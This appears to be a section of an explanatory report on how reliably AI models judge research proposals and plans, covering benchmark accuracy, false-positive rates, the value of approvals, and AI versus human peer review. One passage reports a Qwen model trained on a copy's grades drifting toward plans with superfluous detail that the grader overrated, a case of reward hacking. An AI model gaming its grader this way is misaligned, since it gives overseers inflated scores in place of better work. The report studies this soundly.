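Claude Fable 5 did best of the 19 models, at 60%. The others ranged down to about 41%, and none of them was clearly better or worse than guessing. With so few pairs, these percentages are imprecise:

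margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n) = 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 92) ≈ 0.10

Fable 5's true accuracy could therefore be anywhere from about 50% to 70%. Halving the margin would take about 370 pairs. The real uncertainty is larger than the formula gives, because pairs that share a proposal are not independent.

Picking the best of many models also tends to overstate the winner's accuracy. If 19 models had guessed independently, the best would have reached 60% about half the time. Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 did better than guessing. Its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, and from 46% to 58% when it scored the proposals one at a time. But both tests used the same 92 pairs, so a lucky fit to those pairs could have raised its accuracy in both.

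The human figure has a margin of error of about 9 points. If the two figures are treated as separate samples, the experts' lead over Fable 5 is between about 4 and 30 points, so the experts were probably better. They had also discussed the proposals with a colleague, while the models judged alone.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance at judging proposals, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. A model that is good at other work is therefore not necessarily a good judge.

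### Proposals that answer the same question

Only 18 of the 92 pairs contain two proposals for the same question. These pairs are the closest to a plan review, where every plan has the same goal. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the other 74 pairs. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same setup, it was right on only about 4 of the 18 same-question pairs.

One possible reason is that the models considered how well a proposal answered the question, though the rubric told both them and the researchers not to focus on this. Based on the models' explanations, the question seemed to drive 42% of their predictions on these 18 pairs, compared with 5% on the others. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, accuracy on the 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points, or about three pairs. This matters less in a plan review, because a plan that ignores its brief should lose points.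 But the result suggests that a judge may reward a plan for echoing the brief when experts care more about whether the approach will work.

Examples of the researchers' earlier preferences helped some judges but not others. Judges given examples often relied on shortcuts, such as favoring techniques that a particular researcher liked. Anyone who adds past expert verdicts to a judge's prompt should test the judge on verdicts it hasn't seen.

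The recorded discussions also show why expert preference is only a moderately good reference. About 23% of the disagreements arose because researchers had different expectations about what would work, such as whether a technique would carry over to new cases. Another 21% arose because they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently, and 17% because one researcher misread the proposal. Discussion can correct a misreading, but only an experiment can settle what works, and the people who set the goal have to decide how much novelty matters.

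Verdicts can be checked against citation counts without recruiting experts. *TastyBench* (2025) had models predict from summaries which papers would gather citations faster, and frontier models did badly. *TastyBench* suggests that citations may be a flawed measure of research quality. Many papers also attract citations for reasons that no plan could reveal.

### When model grades improve the plans

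Goel and colleagues found more encouraging evidence when they used a model's grades to train a Qwen model to write plans. Experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's in 70% of comparisons, give or take about 5 points. When all three experts judging a goal agreed, they preferred the trained model's plan 31 times and the original's twice. The average score was 7.3 out of 10 for the original model and 7.9 for the trained one, where 8 means that a graduate student could mostly follow the plan.

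The improvement was uneven. This table shows how often the experts preferred the trained model's plan on each criterion.

| Criterion | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Meets the requirements of the goal | 77.1% |
| Likely to give better results | 73.4% |
| Thorough, sound experiments | 72.5% |
| Clear to carry out | 43.7% |
| Feasible, without needless complexity | 36.4% |

The grader was a copy of the same Qwen model, and it was bad at judging cost and effort. During training, its grades for efficiency kept rising while those from Claude 4 Sonnet, a stronger judge not used in the training, fell. After about 120 training steps, the overall grades diverged too. The later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have led the Qwen grader to score them too highly. Goel and colleagues used the version from step 100 for their main results.

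Someone who repeatedly asks for new plans and keeps whichever one the panel scores highest is also selecting for plans that exploit the panel's weaknesses. This can have the same effect as training the models on the panel's scores, even though a blind review doesn't train them. A judge that took no part in the selection can help detect the problem.

Although the experts preferred the trained model's plans, they agreed only weakly with the model graders on individual plans. When three frontier models graded the plans in the human study, their majority verdict had a Cohen's kappa of 0.297 with the experts, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. That corresponds to agreeing about 65% of the time if chance alone would produce 50% agreement. Training can work with such noisy grades because it uses thousands of them, but someone choosing one plan for one goal has only a few.

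The graders also had help that judges in a plan review usually lack. Their criteria came from a published paper with the same goal, and the experts rated 84% of those criteria as at least necessary for a good plan. During training, the grader also had a reference solution. The result therefore supports giving judges a specific, well-informed rubric, but it is weaker evidence about judges that have to decide for themselves what a good plan needs.

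### Whether judges reject flawed plans

A judge can prefer one plan to another even if neither is sound. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 12 models decide whether a proposal's experiments could properly test its hypothesis. A proposal could fail because, for example, it compares a new method with a poor baseline or lets test data leak into the training data.

The proposals came from 35,209 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, between 2022 and 2026. Reviewers had scored each paper's soundness separately from its novelty and presentation. Ho and colleagues kept papers on which the reviewers largely agreed and dropped those with middling scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro then extracted the hypothesis and experimental plan from each paper, leaving out the results. This produced 1,099 proposals, of which 641 counted as sound and 458 as flawed.

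With a standard prompt, the models approved on average 91.8% of the sound proposals and 74.0% of the flawed ones (the false-positive rate). Ho and colleagues then tried a strict prompt, which told the models to reject a proposal unless the idea and the design were clearly strong. The table shows the average and the results for six of the models.

| Judge | Flawed approved, standard prompt | Sound approved, standard prompt | Flawed approved, strict prompt | Sound approved, strict prompt |
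|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models | 74.0% | 91.8% | 19.9% | 36.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.0% | 99.4% | 60.7% | 76.1% |
| GPT-4o | 94.5% | 98.9% | 12.9% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.0% | 96.1% | 10.9% | 35.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.8% | 97.2% | 27.8% | 66.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.8% | 94.8% | 5.6% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% | 74.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On average, the strict prompt mostly replaced wrong approvals with wrong rejections. GPT-5.4 had been the best judge under the standard prompt, but it rejected everything under the strict one. Claude Opus 4.6 improved, approving far fewer flawed proposals while still recognising two thirds of the sound ones. Because a prompt that helps one judge can make another much worse, each judge needs to be tested separately on plans whose quality is already known.

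The strongest objection to these numbers is that the conference's reviewers had read the whole papers and might have called a paper sound because its results were convincing, which no judge could have known from the plan. To test this, Ho and colleagues recruited 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone, with one researcher per proposal. The models' average false-positive rate on these proposals was 64.8% by the researchers' labels and 65.3% by the conference's, so the source of the labels hardly affected it.

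Going by the published rates, the researchers called 241 of the 327 proposals flawed and 86 sound. They agreed with the conference's labels on 260, or about 80%. In 50 of the 67 disagreements, the conference's reviewers had judged the work sound, but the researcher, who read only the plan, called it flawed. Some of those plans may have looked flawed because they left out a detail that the full paper explained.

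Models catch obvious flaws much more easily. When Ho and colleagues put severe mismatches between hypothesis and experiment into 100 sound proposals, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%, but it was much less sensitive to subtle flaws. Even a separate evaluator that searches published research approved 65.7% of flawed proposals at its most balanced setting, on the subset where Ho and colleagues could compare it.

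The 12 models are now at least several months old, and the gap between GPT-5.4 and Llama shows how much judges can differ. A current model may do better than any of them, but no one can rely on its approval without first measuring its false-positive rate on plans.

### What an approval is worth

One judge's approval is weak evidence that a proposal is sound. At the average rates, a judge approves about 588 of the 641 sound proposals and about 339 of the 458 flawed ones, so about 63% of its approvals are correct. Since 58% of all the proposals are sound, an approval raises the probability that a proposal is sound by only about 5 percentage points.

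The same calculation works for any judge with known error rates. If s is the share of plans that are sound at the start, a is the share of sound plans that the judge approves and f is its false-positive rate, then:

chance that an approved plan is sound = s × a / (s × a + (1 − s) × f)

If several judges make independent errors, the chance that they all approve a proposal is the product of their individual approval rates, a for sound proposals and f for flawed ones. Three average judges would all approve 77% of the sound proposals (0.918³) and 41% of the flawed ones (0.74³).

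| Verdict | Share of sound plans that get it | Share of flawed plans that get it | Chance that the plan is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 58% |
| One approval | 91.8% | 74.0% | 63% |
| Three approvals, independent errors | 77.4% | 40.5% | 73% |
| Three approvals, judges that always agree | 91.8% | 74.0% | 63% |
| One approval, strict prompt | 36.2% | 19.9% | 72% |
| One approval from GPT-5.4, standard prompt | 74.6% | 35.4% | 75% |
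| One rejection, standard prompt | 8.2% | 26.0% | 31% |

If three judges always agree, the second and third add no information. Real panels fall between complete agreement and independence, and since models often make the same mistakes, unanimous approval may be worth much less than 73%. One approval from GPT-5.4 is slightly stronger evidence than three independent approvals from average judges.

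A lenient judge's rejection is more informative than its approval. The rejection lowers the chance that a plan is sound from 58% to 31%, because such a judge rarely rejects sound work. With the strict prompt, an approval is more informative. It raises the chance to 72%, while a rejection lowers it only to 53%, because the judge also rejects most sound plans. Someone with many candidate plans and little time could therefore use a lenient judge to decide which ones to drop, while someone about to spend a lot of money on one plan would learn more from a strict judge's approval.

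How much an approval tells us depends as much on the share of plans that are sound to begin with as on the judge. The 12 researchers labeled only 26% of the 327 proposals as sound. If an average judge approves a proposal, the chance that it is sound rises to 33%, and three independent approvals raise it to 50%. For an unusually hard goal, the initial share of sound plans could easily be as low as 26%.

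Leniency matters less when choosing between plans, because a judge that approves nearly everything may still score the better plan higher. Yes-or-no verdicts alone would not help much with that choice. If a judge assessed one sound and one flawed proposal separately, with a coin toss to settle ties, the average judge would pick the sound one 59% of the time and GPT-5.4 would pick it 70% of the time. Scores on a finer scale might separate the two plans more often.

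### Finding faults in finished papers

Models look much stronger when the task is to write a useful critique. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compares AI and human reviews of 124 academic papers from many fields. The human reviews were a harder standard to beat than ordinary peer review. They came from a Harvard service that pays experts to help authors improve their drafts, and 88% of the 74 authors who answered a survey rated the quality of their review as high or very high.

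Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed every paper twice. The first time, it had only the paper and the guidelines that the human reviewers had received. The second time, it had a prompt written for the task and could search the web, which it did about 12 times per review. GPT-5.5 then identified the topics a review should cover, using only the paper, to keep irrelevant topics out of the comparison. After that, it compared the AI and human reviews.

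The AI reviews won on every criterion, by wide margins. They cited no invented sources and made incorrect claims about a third as often as the human reviews. An AI judge might prefer AI writing, as the judges in the physics study seemed to, so King and Worthington also tested versions of the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style. Dolan reported that former journal editors also preferred the AI's reviews in a blind comparison.

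King and Worthington cite two earlier comparisons with opposite results. On 119 articles in the journal *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. On 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors judging blind rated AI reviews higher than human ones on five of seven criteria. The comparisons used different models and papers, so the newer result may reflect better models, a better prompt or different standards for a good review.

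Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had expert scientists assess each criticism in a review separately, which comes closer to checking for specific flaws. GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers. The university's own reviewing tool raised 4.7 objections per paper, and 95.5% of them held up. A rival tool raised 18.6 per paper, but only 57.6% held up, so its users would have to discard about eight objections per paper.

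These results are compatible with the high false-positive rates in *SoundnessBench*, because a model can list excellent objections to a paper and still fail to decide whether any is fatal. The reviewers in the Harvard study were told not to focus on whether a paper met a particular journal's standard, and nobody measured whether the papers improved after revision. Finished papers also give a reviewer more evidence than plans do, since an implausible result can expose a faulty method.

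Asking the judges for specific objections as well as scores makes a plan review easier to check. An expert can confirm or dismiss an objection such as "Step 3 uses the same data to choose the method and to test it" in minutes, whereas a score of 6 for soundness contains no specific claim to check. The expert should also read at least one plan before seeing the objections, because a list written by models draws attention away from whatever the models missed.

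### Carrying out the plans

For plans with fully specified rules, a program called a validator can simulate the plan. Someone first describes the starting conditions, the goal, and what each action requires and changes. The validator then goes through the steps in order. If a laboratory plan measures samples in week 3 but they only arrive in week 4, the validator stops at the measurement and reports the missing condition. If every step is possible, it checks whether the final state meets the goal.

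A validator's verdict doesn't depend on taste or on who wrote the plan. But it can be wrong if the description is inaccurate or incomplete. For example, if nobody recorded that an instrument is booked in week 5, a plan that needs it that week will pass.

Open-ended plans have to be tried out. Sherburn (2026) did this in *TasteVal* for eight AI research tasks. A model designed experiments, a separate coding model ran them and reported the results, and the first model used those results to design the next round. The coding model stayed the same throughout, so no model could win through better programming. Each attempt ended after 40 hours of computing on a high-end AI chip or 120 hours of clock time.

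Sherburn recruited 24 human experts for comparison, at least two per task, and used the best expert attempt on each task as the standard. Of 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5 did best. To match its score, the experts would have needed 2.3 times as much computing time for their experiments (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Each of its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's.

This result is much better than the near-chance scores in *TASTE*, but the two tests measure different abilities. In *TasteVal*, the models wrote plans and could correct them after each experiment, while a judge in a blind review sees a fixed text and gets no feedback. *TasteVal* also scored measurable results, whereas the labels in *TASTE* were opinions about proposals that nobody carried out. For some of the models' apparent errors in *TASTE*, the researchers may have preferred the proposal that would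 have worked less well.

Other work has also found AI-generated research ideas successful in practice. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI systems propose ways to train failures such as deception and flattery out of small models, then measured the trained models on public safety tests. The best proposals reduced the failures and worked on a test the systems hadn't optimised for. As in *TasteVal*, the systems could discard ideas that failed because they had a measurable target.

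Plans without that feedback may disappoint more often. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) compared the results when people carried out research ideas from language models and from humans. Ho and colleagues cite it as evidence that the gap between an idea's apparent promise and its results can widen once somebody implements it. They also cite an earlier study by the same group, in which models' ideas could be novel but were weaker on feasibility. If the same holds for plans, high ratings before execution are least trustworthy on feasibility, which matters most to whoever has to do the work.

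None of these execution studies checked a panel's verdicts on rival plans. Doing so requires carrying out some of the losing plans as well as the winner. Where full projects are too expensive, researchers can learn a good deal by piloting the riskiest step in each plan. For the inflation plans, that would mean checking whether the solutions are stable before spending months on predictions for telescopes.

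In a fair comparison, the measure of success is fixed in advance, and the people carrying out the plans don't know which one the panel preferred. The same team should carry out both plans, or teams should be assigned at random, because a skilled team can make a weak plan succeed. The comparison also needs more goals than most reviews have. If the winner and one randomly chosen loser were carried out for each of 20 goals, a panel that guessed would have about a 6% chance of picking the more successful plan at least 14 times. Even 14 correct choices out of 20 would be only modest evidence that the panel can tell which plan will work.
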